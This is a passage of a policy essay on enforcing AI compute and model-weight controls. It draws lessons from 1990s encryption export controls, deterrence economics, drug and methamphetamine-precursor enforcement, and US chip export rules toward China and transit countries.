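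Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court in 1995, after the State Department told him that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him, by two votes to one, in *Bernstein v. United States*. It held that source code can be a form of expression, and that officials could not require a licence to publish it when they had almost unlimited discretion and no court had to review their decisions promptly. The ruling did not set a lasting precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules. In 2000 another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not strike down the controls.

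Meanwhile, foreign companies were filling the market. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 of the 805 used strong encryption.

Estimates of the cost to American industry varied widely. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council report, put lost sales at a few hundred million dollars a year or more. The Economic Strategy Institute, a think tank, estimated in 1998 that the controls would cost the American economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. The institute tried to include the effects on other industries, such as slower growth in online trade, and relied heavily on guesses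 about a market that barely existed. Both estimates were large enough to unite the software industry against the controls.

In January 2000 the government relented. It let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review, and let anyone publish source code online after notifying the authorities.

### Britain's order to Apple

Britain returned to the problem in January 2025, when the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts users' cloud storage so that even Apple can't read it. Reporters revealed the order in February. Apple refused to build a way in and instead withdrew the feature from new British users. It also challenged the order before a tribunal.

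American officials objected because the order could have covered users anywhere. In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Britain had agreed to drop it. In October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order, limited to British users. Nine months of pressure had left people in Britain with weaker protection than Apple's customers elsewhere, and there was no public sign that the government had gained the access it wanted.

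The case shows that a government still has power over which software features a company offers in its country. It could make a global company remove a feature there, but could not force it to redesign its product. Anyone in Britain who cared enough could still encrypt their files with a free program.

### Failure or useful delay?

The American controls arguably failed. From 1991, a determined user anywhere could get strong encryption. Prosecutors never charged the man who had made this possible, foreign firms sold hundreds of alternatives, and the government eventually abandoned the rules. The controls also did lasting damage to security. In 2015, researchers found that many websites and browsers still accepted the deliberately weakened keys of the 1990s, and that attackers could trick modern software into using them.

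Intelligence agencies could reasonably have seen the encryption controls differently. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and for much of the 1990s the international versions of American browsers and office programs had 40-bit keys. Some companies sold the weak version in the United States too, because maintaining two versions was a nuisance. The National Research Council's panel criticized the policy but accepted that it had slowed the spread of strong encryption. The delay lasted almost nine years, from the release of PGP to the new rules of 2000.

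The controls probably weren't responsible for all of it. Strong encryption stayed unusual long after it became legal to export. The share of pages loaded in Firefox over an encrypted connection reached half only around the beginning of 2017, 17 years after the liberalisation. Cost, inconvenience and lack of interest evidently also held encryption back, and would have done so in the 1990s even without export rules.

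Still, the delay was useful to the agencies because they wanted to read a large volume of ordinary communications, and most people obeyed the rule by default even though anyone could get around it. A rule meant to keep a dangerous model away from a few determined people has to stop those few. Even if 99% of users never download the forbidden weights, the rule fails if the other 1% includes everyone who wants to misuse them.

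### How far the comparison holds for weights

Encryption software and model weights are both easy to copy, and publishers of either can claim a right to free speech. The claim is probably weaker for weights. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other, as Bernstein argued, but nobody can read the hundreds of billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. But researchers do learn a lot from studying published weights, and the American courts haven't settled the question. A licensing system that gave officials wide discretion and no deadlines would invite the same objection that succeeded in *Bernstein*.

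The largest difference between encryption and frontier models is in who can produce them. One programmer wrote PGP, and by 1999 hundreds of companies were making encryption products. A government that wanted to stop new encryption programs had to watch every competent mathematician. Frontier models are so expensive to train that a government would have to watch only a dozen firms to stop new weights, though some of those firms are in China, and the number of firms will grow as training gets cheaper.

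Running a model also requires hardware. PGP ran on a home computer, but DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes, so holding them requires at least nine H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. In practice that means two servers with 16 chips in total, which would cost about $280,000 at the average price in the Super Micro case. A criminal group or a small company could afford these servers, and they would not be noticeable in satellite images.

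Running a model on a large scale is harder to hide. If a 16-chip installation can run 500 copies of an AI agent at once, running 500,000 takes 16,000 chips, and a site that size is mostly visible. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if applied at the right chokepoints, and tracking chips is the obvious candidate. It can limit how much an outsider does with a stolen or published model, but it can't prevent all use.

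Securing weights against theft has no real counterpart in the history of encryption controls. Those controls made products worse for buyers, so companies and customers had good reason to resist them. Guarding weights costs the developer money and slows its researchers, but it protects the developer's property and takes nothing away from customers. A ban on open release would be much closer to the encryption controls. Developers would lose a way to compete, users would lose a tool they can run and modify themselves, and foreign suppliers would gain the business, as they did in the 1990s.

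## Penalties and enforcement effort: the evidence from drug markets

Severe penalties can make up for weak detection, but they usually stop doing so well before they reach the size that a ban on dangerous training would need. They are tempting because raising a maximum fine costs a legislature almost nothing, while inspectors, chip tracking and better security all cost money. The deterrence condition also seems to support them, since doubling the penalty has the same effect in it as doubling the detection rate. Drug enforcement offers some of the best evidence on what extra effort achieves.

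### Trading detection for severity

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of the 1968 article that set out the condition, looked for the mix of policing and punishment that costs society least:

social loss = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O

O is the number of offences, p is the share that end in a conviction, and f is the punishment, converted into money. D(O) is the net harm from the offences and C(p, O) is the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the cost of punishing them. The factor b is about zero for fines, because the government receives what the offender loses. It is above one for prison, because the public pays for guards and buildings on top of what the prisoner loses.

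If offenders cared only about the expected penalty, p × f, where p is the chance of being caught and f is the size of the penalty, a government could halve p, double f and get the same deterrence with fewer investigators. It could repeat this until it caught almost nobody and imposed ruinous penalties on the few it caught.

But Becker noted that people with experience of the courts generally believed the certainty of punishment deterred crime more than its severity, which in his model would mean that offenders enjoy risk. Later researchers have mostly confirmed the pattern but found more ordinary explanations. Many offenders don't expect to be caught, and they give little weight to the later years of a long sentence. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of deterrence research found much better evidence that a higher chance of arrest deters people than that longer sentences do. California's three-strikes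 law threatened offenders with 25 years to life for a third serious conviction. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated in 2007 that it reduced felony arrests among people with two strikes by 17% to 20%, which is a small effect for such a large increase in punishment.

Most of this research is about street crime. A company whose finance staff compare fines with profits may respond more strongly to harsher penalties than a burglar does.

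### A $100 million smuggling deal

Suppose a smuggler buys $100 million of AI servers and resells them in China at 1.5 times the list price. The gain is $50 million before other costs. At the 25% detection rate in Epoch AI's central estimate, the penalty has to exceed $200 million to deter the deal. At 10%, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, it has to exceed $500 million.

The maximum civil fine for breaking export controls is twice the value of the transaction, which would be $200 million in this example. At a 10% detection rate, that is $300 million too low. The criminal fine adds very little because it is capped at $1 million per violation. But under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section on export controls, a convicted smuggler also forfeits the gross proceeds, here $150 million.

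| Penalty | Amount | Detection rate needed to cancel a $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine only | $1 million | Not enough even at 100% |
| Civil maximum | $200 million | 25% |
| Civil maximum, criminal fine and forfeiture | $351 million | 14% |
| Proposed civil maximum (four times the transaction) | $400 million | 12.5% |
| Proposed civil maximum, criminal fine and forfeiture | $551 million | 9% |

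The proposed maximum comes from the ECRA Penalty Increase Act, described in the Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (2025). A House committee approved the bill 44–0 in April 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2025). A Senate version followed in June, and BillTrack50's *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2026) lists it as still in committee.

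Congress is also considering a way to raise the detection rate. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay people who tell BIS about illegal exports, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). If rewards raised the detection rate from 25% to 35%, the penalty needed in this example would fall from $200 million to about $143 million.

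In the table, every detected smuggler pays the full penalty, but BIS usually settles for less than the maximum, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq. In 2024 it fined the chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000 for shipping $17.1 million of wafers to a restricted Chinese company, Manufacturing Dive reported. The maximum fine was $34.2 million. If GlobalFoundries had earned a margin of only 10% on the wafers, its gain would have been more than three times the fine. GlobalFoundries had reported the violation itself, and a discount for self-reporting is sensible because it saves BIS the work of finding the case. But a discount this large leaves very little penalty for a company that weighs the likely fine against the profit.

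Applied Materials paid the maximum fine, $252 million. It had sent about $126 million of chipmaking equipment to a restricted Chinese company through South Korea in 2021 and 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). At its usual gross margin of about 47%, it would have earned roughly $59 million on the sales. So even one of the largest fines in the agency's history would deter a similar sale only if the chance of paying it were above about 23%.

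### Offenders who cannot pay, and courts that will not convict

A fine can't take more than the offender owns. If a pass-through company has $10 million left when investigators arrive, it can lose only that $10 million, whatever the statute allows. A fine of that size won't deter a company that stands to gain $50 million, even if detection is certain. The man accused in the $300 million California case owns a technology company near Los Angeles, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The maximum civil penalty for that amount is over $600 million, which very few private owners could pay.

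Prison solves part of this problem because anyone can lose years of freedom. The Department of Justice announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, had pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. He faced up to ten years in prison, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*.

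Even so, a low detection rate weakens the threat of prison as much as the threat of fines. Suppose a broker would earn $2 million from a deal and has a 25% chance of conviction. To deter the broker, the sentence must seem worse than losing $8 million. Someone who values a year of freedom at $500,000 would have to expect a 16-year sentence if convicted, which is not far below the 20-year maximum. If the chance of conviction were 50%, eight years would be enough.

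Very severe penalties can also make convictions less likely. In eighteenth-century England, juries often valued stolen goods just below the amount that carried the death penalty. A modern judge might demand stronger proof before closing a company than before fining it. If raising a penalty from $200 million to $500 million cut the chance of conviction from 25% to 10%, the expected penalty would still be $50 million.

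The economist George Stigler pointed out another problem in 1970. Someone who has already committed a small offence has no reason to stop there if a large one carries the same penalty. If a law closed any company that exceeded a compute threshold by a few per cent, a developer already that far over would have little reason not to exceed it tenfold. Legislators therefore need to reserve the harshest penalties for the largest or most deliberate violations.

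Delay weakens penalties too. In November 2026 a Brooklyn jury convicted the Chinese technology company Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and conspiracy to steal trade secrets (Frank 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). Huawei plans to appeal. The case first drew international attention in 2018, and in the eight years before the verdict Huawei expanded into chipmaking and became a domestic alternative to Nvidia. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year would treat a $100 million fine eight years away as equivalent to about $47 million today.

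### What would deter a large developer

An eight-week licensing review could cost a large developer about $150 million in lost or postponed sales. If the maximum fine for skipping the review were $1 million per violation, as in California's current law, the developer would ignore the requirement even if detection were certain. At a 25% detection rate, the state would have to count 600 violations in the same case for the expected fine to equal the gain from skipping the review.

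Suspending the developer's licence would be much more effective. A company with $10 billion in annual sales would lose about $830 million in a month's suspension. At a 25% detection rate, the expected loss would be about $208 million, more than the gain from skipping the review. The penalty also grows with the company, so legislators don't have to keep updating it. But the threat only works if the developer believes officials would carry it out despite the harm to its customers.

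Personal liability addresses a different weakness. The executives who decide to skip a review don't pay the company's fine, and their bonuses may depend on the release. A law could reclaim those bonuses, bar the executives from the industry, or imprison them if they deliberately concealed what they had done. BIS noted that the senior executives responsible for Applied Materials' illegal shipments no longer worked there, which is a mild version of the same idea. But harsh personal penalties for honest mistakes would be unwise because they would discourage people from reporting those mistakes.

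Losing access to chips might be the penalty a developer fears most. After certain convictions, the Commerce Department can deny a person or company export privileges for up to ten years, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*. It can also issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days without first hearing from the company. Other businesses then break the law if they take part in an export transaction with the denied company. Frontier training compute is growing about fivefold a year, so a foreign developer that couldn't add chips for a year might have only a fifth of its rivals' compute for its next model.

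A denial order would affect an American developer that buys its chips at home less, because the order covers exports. Congress would have to create a domestic equivalent. The threat of an order would also do little to deter a developer that the US government has already cut off. Huawei's growth into a chipmaker shows that a company may build its own supply once it has no access left to lose.

### Drug prices and the cost of risk

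Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman set out the standard economic account of drug enforcement in "Risks and Prices" (1986). Drug sellers treat the risks of prison, seizure and violence as business costs, and they charge enough to make those risks worthwhile. Tougher enforcement should therefore raise prices, and higher prices should reduce use. Researchers can test whether a crackdown worked by checking whether prices rose.

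By this test, American enforcement did badly. The number of people in prisons and jails for drug offences rose from about 40,000 in 1980 to over 450,000 in the early 2000s. Retail prices of cocaine and heroin, adjusted for inflation and purity, fell by roughly 80% between 1981 and 2003.

Prices might have fallen even further without the arrests. Ilyana Kuziemko and Steven Levitt estimated in 2004 that tougher punishment since 1985 had made cocaine 5% to 15% more expensive than it would otherwise have been. This is evidence of some deterrence, but the effect was small given the hundreds of thousands of additional prison places.

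The return is poor partly because dealers are easy to replace. When police arrest a street seller, they remove one worker but leave the customers, suppliers and profits, so someone else can often take over the same corner within days. According to *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy*, the available evidence doesn't suggest that arresting dealers or seizing drugs affects supply in the long run.

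Production also moves between countries. According to UN figures, the area planted with coca in Peru fell from about 115,000 hectares in 1995 to under 40,000 in 1999, after a campaign against the flights that carried coca products to Colombia and a collapse in coca prices. Over the same period, the area in Colombia rose from about 51,000 hectares to 160,000. The total for Peru, Bolivia and Colombia barely changed.

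Seizures are a poor measure of success, since police may seize more drugs simply because there are more to seize. In Pennsylvania, methamphetamine seizures rose by 1,500% between 2008 and 2023, according to *Changes in Stimulant Use Over Time*, while increased trafficking drove prices down and made drugs more potent. BIS could similarly seize more AI chips every year even as smuggling grows.

Under the risks-and-prices model, prison also seems to add little to the price of a smuggled chip. Suppose four people run the $100 million deal, and each would serve five years if convicted and values a year of freedom at $500,000. At a 25% chance of conviction, the risk costs them $2.5 million in total, or 2.5% of the servers' list price. A street dealer who takes a similar risk for a few thousand dollars' worth of drugs has to add a far larger percentage to the price. So most of the 50% to 100% premium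 on smuggled chips probably comes from scarcity and the trouble of arranging the deals.

### The 1995 strike on methamphetamine ingredients

Methamphetamine is a closer comparison to AI because its makers depended on a concentrated legal industry. They usually made the drug from one of two precursor chemicals, ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which drug companies also use in cold remedies. Only nine factories worldwide produced these chemicals, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*. In mid-1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two suppliers that had apparently provided more than half of the precursors used by American methamphetamine makers.

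Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, followed what happened next using records of prices, hospital admissions, drug treatment, arrests and drug tests, many of them from California.

| Measure | Change after the strike | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Mostly within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Mostly within 18 months |
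| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% | Mostly within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Mostly within 18 months |
| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall | |

Methamphetamine use among people who had been arrested also fell by 55%. The study compares the market before and after a single event, so something else could explain part of the change. But the changes were large and sudden and appeared in several separate sets of records, which makes coincidence unlikely. Such evidence is rare in drug policy, as Pollack pointed out in *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War*.

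In an earlier version of the study, which Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*, Dobkin and Nicosia called the operation possibly the DEA's greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major illegal drug. They attributed this to the concentrated market for ingredients, and doubted that the agency could repeat the result with cocaine or heroin. They were also disappointed that the health benefits were only temporary.

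The effect faded because drug makers found other supplies. Many switched to pseudoephedrine tablets, and small laboratories spread. Authorities seized 5,786 amphetamine and methamphetamine laboratories in 1998, and the number had risen every year since 1995, according to a U.S. Senate (1999) hearing. The DEA told Congress that Canada became a source after later operations reduced the illegal pseudoephedrine trade inside the United States. Canada then tightened its rules, with U.S. encouragement.

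States later restricted sales of cold medicine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, used differences in when states introduced these laws to separate their effects from national trends. They estimated that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but found no evidence that people used less of the drug. Large Mexican producers were already supplying much of the market. During the 2010s, cheap and potent Mexican methamphetamine replaced the domestic product, according to *Potency-Enhancing Synthetics in the Drug Overdose Epidemic*.

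Other studies disagree about how well precursor controls work. Giommoni's *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* reviewed twelve studies by one research team and found that the rules were associated with lower purity, fewer seizures and less demand for treatment. Sceptics think other changes in the drug market may explain part of those results. In the Czech Republic, where many small producers made methamphetamine, *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found that the market had not clearly shrunk and that organised crime played a growing role. Precursor rules seem to work best when a few suppliers serve most of the market and illegal producers can't quickly find others.

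### How far chips resemble drugs

Advanced chips meet those conditions better than methamphetamine precursors did in 1995.

| | Cocaine and heroin | Methamphetamine precursors | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Many small farms and laboratories | Nine factories | A few factories, mostly TSMC's |
| Buyers | Millions of users | Illegal laboratories | Companies and states, often buying hundreds or thousands of chips |
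| Alternatives after a crackdown | Other growing regions | Tablets and other countries | Chinese chips, older stock and rented computing |
| Useful life | Used once | Used once | Several years |

Smugglers can't make their own frontier chips, so they have to divert them from the legal market. But after a crackdown in one country, they can find a new pass-through company in another, just as precursor dealers moved to Canada. Controls that track chips across every country are therefore more useful than a crackdown in one.

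Intercepting chips also hurts smugglers much more than intercepting cocaine hurts traffickers. In the 2000s a kilogram of cocaine cost about $2,000 when it left Colombia and sold for more than $100,000 on American streets. If police seized half of all shipments, traffickers would have to send two kilograms for each one that arrived, which would add only about $2,000, or 2%, to the final price. A smuggled chip costs its seller half to two-thirds of the black-market price. If officials intercepted half of those shipments, smugglers would have to buy two chips for each one they delivered, and a chip that now sells at 1.5 times the list price would have to sell at about 2.5 times. Enforcement raises the price this way only if officials stop the chips in transit, since an arrest ten months later adds nothing to the cost of delivery.

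A temporary disruption achieves less with chips than with drugs in one respect, because people use up drugs but chips keep working. Based on Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025, stopping all smuggling for four months would have kept out about 160,000 H100-equivalents, or 8% of China's total computing capacity at the time. Still, newer chips are so much better that a delay of several months can matter in a close race between developers.

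Price is also a weak barrier to a state-backed project. If a crackdown tripled the price of chips, as the 1995 strike did for methamphetamine, a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $530 million instead of $177 million. Many companies would give up or rent computing abroad, but a government that thought the project vital would probably pay. To stop such a buyer, enforcers have to cut the number of chips available.

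### When violations outnumber investigators

A crackdown also has to overcome a problem Kleiman described in *When Brute Force Fails* (2009). An agency with a fixed budget can punish only a limited number of people a year. If violations rise, each violator's chance of punishment falls, which encourages more violations.

Suppose 100 distributors could each gain $50 million by diverting chips and would pay a $200 million penalty if convicted. They will violate the rule if their chance of punishment is below 25%. The agency can complete 20 cases a year.

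| Distributors violating | Chance of punishment | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | Violating still pays, so nobody stops |
| 80 | 25% | The tipping point |
| 60 | 33% | Violating no longer pays, so more stop |

The same budget and penalty can therefore lead to widespread smuggling or to almost none, depending on where the market starts. If the agency could complete 30 cases in one year, each of 100 violators would face a 30% chance of punishment, and most would have reason to stop. Once only ten were left, three cases a year would keep the chance at 30%. A short, large increase in effort can thus cost less than a permanent increase that never reaches the tipping point.

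BIS shows signs of being on the wrong side of this point. Peters, its enforcement chief, told Congress that violators exploit the agency's small staff by diverting more goods through more complicated networks. Epoch AI thinks the volume of smuggling tripled in 2025. If the number of violations also tripled while BIS kept finding the same number, a 25% detection rate would fall to about 8%, and the penalty needed to deter the $100 million deal would rise from $200 million to $600 million.

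Kleiman's remedy was to concentrate on a few violators at a time and tell them so in advance. Suppose an agency can punish only one of ten distributors. If all ten violate the rule and it picks one at random, each faces a 10% chance of punishment. But the agency could publish a ranked list and promise to punish the highest-ranked violator. The first distributor would then be certain to be punished if it violated the rule, so it would comply. The second would then be next in line for punishment, so it would comply too, and so on down the list. In theory, the agency could deter all ten without punishing anyone.

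This requires the agency to notice violations quickly, which BIS often can't do when diversions are hidden. The approach is better suited to supervising known developers. A regulator with too few lawyers could announce that it would act first on, say, any missing safety test for cyberattacks, and then do so.

Evidence from policing is encouraging but uneven. In Boston in 1996, police and other agencies told violent gangs that if any member killed someone, every agency would turn its attention to the whole gang. Anthony Braga and colleagues found that youth homicides fell by 63%, although homicides were also falling in other cities. A 2018 review by Braga, David Weisburd and Brandon Turchan found moderate reductions in crime across 24 evaluations of similar programmes, but none was a randomised trial.

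Hawaii tested a related idea by quickly and reliably jailing people on probation for a few days each time they failed a drug test. In a randomised trial of almost 500 people, those in the programme were 55% less likely to be arrested for a new crime over a year. But a larger trial at four sites on the American mainland, published in 2016, found no overall reduction in arrests. The result evidently depends heavily on local courts and agencies, so a regulator shouldn't assume that the same procedure will work as well elsewhere.

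For chips, BIS could announce that it would visit the 50 largest foreign buyers of AI servers six times a year, without notice, and switch on a random sample of machines each time. That would be 300 visits a year, compared with the 1,840 end-use checks it completed in fiscal year 2025, although these visits would take longer than most. It would need to keep some checks for smaller buyers, or smugglers would split their orders among them. It would also have to make sure that distributors and cloud companies knew about the policy, but CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that government training and outreach have slowed while fines are rising.

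## Developers and governments that do not cooperate

Fines and inspections require a government that is willing to order them and able to carry them out. A developer can move abroad, but it still needs customers and chips, which gives outsiders some leverage over it. A foreign government can ignore violations on its territory, often to protect investment, and the threat of a larger loss can persuade it to enforce the rules. A government can also run the forbidden project itself, and if it thinks the project is vital to its security, it may accept almost any loss to continue.

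### Developers that move abroad

Governments can regulate what a company sells to their citizens even if it operates outside their jurisdiction. The EU's AI Act covers any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever its offices are. Suppose a developer makes $1 billion a year in profit from European customers. It will accept rules that cost $50 million a year, but it will leave Europe if obeying them means giving up a model worth $3 billion elsewhere. Threatening to withdraw market access therefore works well for enforcing testing and reporting duties but poorly for enforcing a ban. It gives Europe no influence over a developer that sells nothing there.

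When a developer withholds a model from a market, users there bear some of the burden. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal model from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. European companies lost access to the model, but Meta kept training it.

A developer that moves also needs chips, and US export law can apply to chips made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan falls under US law if its makers used certain American software or equipment, as the makers of nearly all advanced AI chips do. A company with a Chinese parent also needs a licence for advanced chips, even if it is outside China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*. A Chinese developer therefore cannot avoid the licence requirement by opening a subsidiary in Singapore. The requirement dates from November 2023, and BIS (2026) restated it in guidance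 in May.

A developer might gain more by moving its headquarters, but the government it leaves may object. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. China's commerce ministry responded by reviewing whether the deal complied with Chinese export and investment rules.

### Governments that tolerate violations

Chip smuggling depends on countries where a buyer can receive servers legally and send them on. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS said these countries had a higher than normal risk of diversion. It exempted companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if the exporter files certain reports.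 An American developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore would lose this exemption and need licences for its chips there.

BIS also threatened governments that tolerate evasion of the rule. It will watch for such countries and may restrict imports from them, require more licences or downgrade their status under US export law. It may also blacklist the foreign companies involved.

Honest operators in these countries will bear much of the cost. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) reports that Thai data centres could face higher costs and that American cloud companies could gain an advantage over them. If BIS is as slow as it was in 2025, a Thai company will wait about two months for a licence and may lose a customer to an American competitor that doesn't need one. Thai officials therefore have a reason to see the rule as industrial policy, which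 makes them less likely to help American investigators.

Pressure can still change a government's policy. In July 2025, while the United States was considering restrictions on Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or tranship American AI chips. This gave it a legal basis for stopping shipments that had previously broken only American law.

A threat works only if the other government thinks the United States is likely enough to carry it out. If a country earns $1 billion from tolerating violations and would lose $4 billion under American restrictions, the threat gives it a financial reason to stop only if it believes the chance of those restrictions is above 25%. Each time Washington announces a rule and then drops it, the country is likely to lower its estimate of that chance.

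Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that each country regulate its own frontier developers and that an international agency certify that it is doing so properly. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", a country without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips. This is modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members get access to civilian nuclear technology in exchange for giving up weapons and accepting inspections. Belfield would start with chip identification numbers and a registry, then add random audits and controls inside the chips.

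This gives a government something to gain by cooperating, which a threat of sanctions doesn't. It should also be easier to run than its nuclear counterpart in one respect. Belfield notes that each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list is made by between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many of the steps in making AI chips are each carried out by only one to three companies.

The plan depends on those few suppliers and their governments staying united. It also depends on a willingness to withdraw a country's certificate. Withdrawal would cost chip companies their sales in that country, so they would lobby against it. A country that already has enough chips for a forbidden project would have much less to lose from withdrawal.

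### Chips that users rent from abroad

For years, a Chinese developer could legally rent chips in a foreign data centre even if it could not legally import them. BIS closed much of this gap in the same rule by regulating the supply of chips to the data centre, without requiring a licence for the rental itself. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing capacity to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

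Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days and 10^25 in just over a year. The threshold is therefore low enough to stop a single data centre from giving Chinese customers enough computing power for a frontier training run. But it applies to each data centre or group of linked ones, so a customer who rents from several unconnected companies may stay below it at each one.

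The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. A data centre needs a licence if it later starts serving enough Chinese customers, even if it bought its chips for another purpose. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's claims about the legality of past arrangements are contestable, so the agency may have to defend them in court.

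BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. This spares a large and mostly harmless business, but officials will have to determine whether a Chinese social media company is training a recommender or a language model on the chips it rents. Location checks can't show which, and the company renting out the chips may not know.

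### Governments that run the project themselves

Fines cannot be enforced against a government that breaks the rules, so the usual next step is economic sanctions. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues examined 204 uses of sanctions in the twentieth century and judged that about a third had at least partly succeeded. The share was about half when the aim was a modest change of policy, and lower when the aim was to weaken a country's military power. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined 40 cases that an earlier edition of this research had counted as successes, and accepted only five.

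A government that sees advanced AI as a military necessity is one of the harder cases. Sanctions can still slow its project and raise the cost, and they show other governments what to expect. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, which lose exports and may face retaliation.

Denying chips hinders the project more directly. But high prices alone won't stop a government, so the enforcer has to limit how many chips the government can get, and keep doing so for years.

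### Whether anyone believes the threat

American policy on China shows how hard it is to keep that up.

| Date | US decision | China's access to computing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Require a licence for the H20, which stops sales | Tighter |
| July–August 2025 | Allow H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue | Looser |
| September 2025 | Issue the Affiliates Rule | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year | Looser |
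| December 2025–January 2026 | Allow H200 sales case by case, with a 25% charge | Looser |
| 9 November 2026 | Extend the suspension to 10 January 2027 | No change |
| 19 November 2026 | Restrict remote access and require licences for five more countries | Tighter |

In April 2025 the United States stopped sales of the H20 chip to China on national security grounds. Eight months later the president agreed to sell China the H200, which is more than six times as fast at arithmetic.

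BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. A seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many units of a chip as it ships to American customers, and the Chinese buyer must screen its remote users. If American customers bought a million H200s, Chinese customers could buy up to 500,000. That is not far below the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025.

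The case for these sales is reasonable. Legal sales could take customers from smugglers, because a buyer who pays the whole 25% charge still pays less than the black market premium of 50% to 100%. Officials would also know who had the chips. But the charge makes it harder to argue that the sales are dangerous, because governments don't normally accept a fee for something they believe they must prevent.

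The Affiliates Rule shows how quickly an export control can become a concession in negotiations. US export law names thousands of restricted foreign companies, and a listed company can get around the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS issued the rule in September 2025 to extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China responded in October with broad export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Some of its rules applied to foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese material, much as American rules apply to foreign products made with American technology. After President Trump met President Xi at the end of that month, both governments suspended their measures for a year, the Affiliates Rule after about six weeks in force.

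BIS had set the one-year suspension of its affiliates rule to end on 9 November 2026. Four days before that date, it filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the rule on hold until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connected the extension to the trade truce. A company that wants to buy through an unlisted subsidiary has two more months to do so, but cannot know what will happen after that.

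A week later the administration tightened controls again. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) reported that the administration issued the remote access rule just as Trump was leaving for China to meet Xi. Unusually for an agency describing its own regulation, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Chinese officials could easily conclude that the rule was a bargaining position and that Washington might drop it in return for a concession elsewhere.

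Trading away a control isn't always a mistake. The United States got rare earths in return, and a government that could never relax its restrictions would have nothing to offer. But a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe has to stay in force through trade disputes, and this one was traded away in its first. The uncertainty also hurts countries that cooperate. A Malaysian data centre company that planned around the Diffusion Rule in January 2025 saw the US government abandon it in May and then impose different licence requirements in November 2026.

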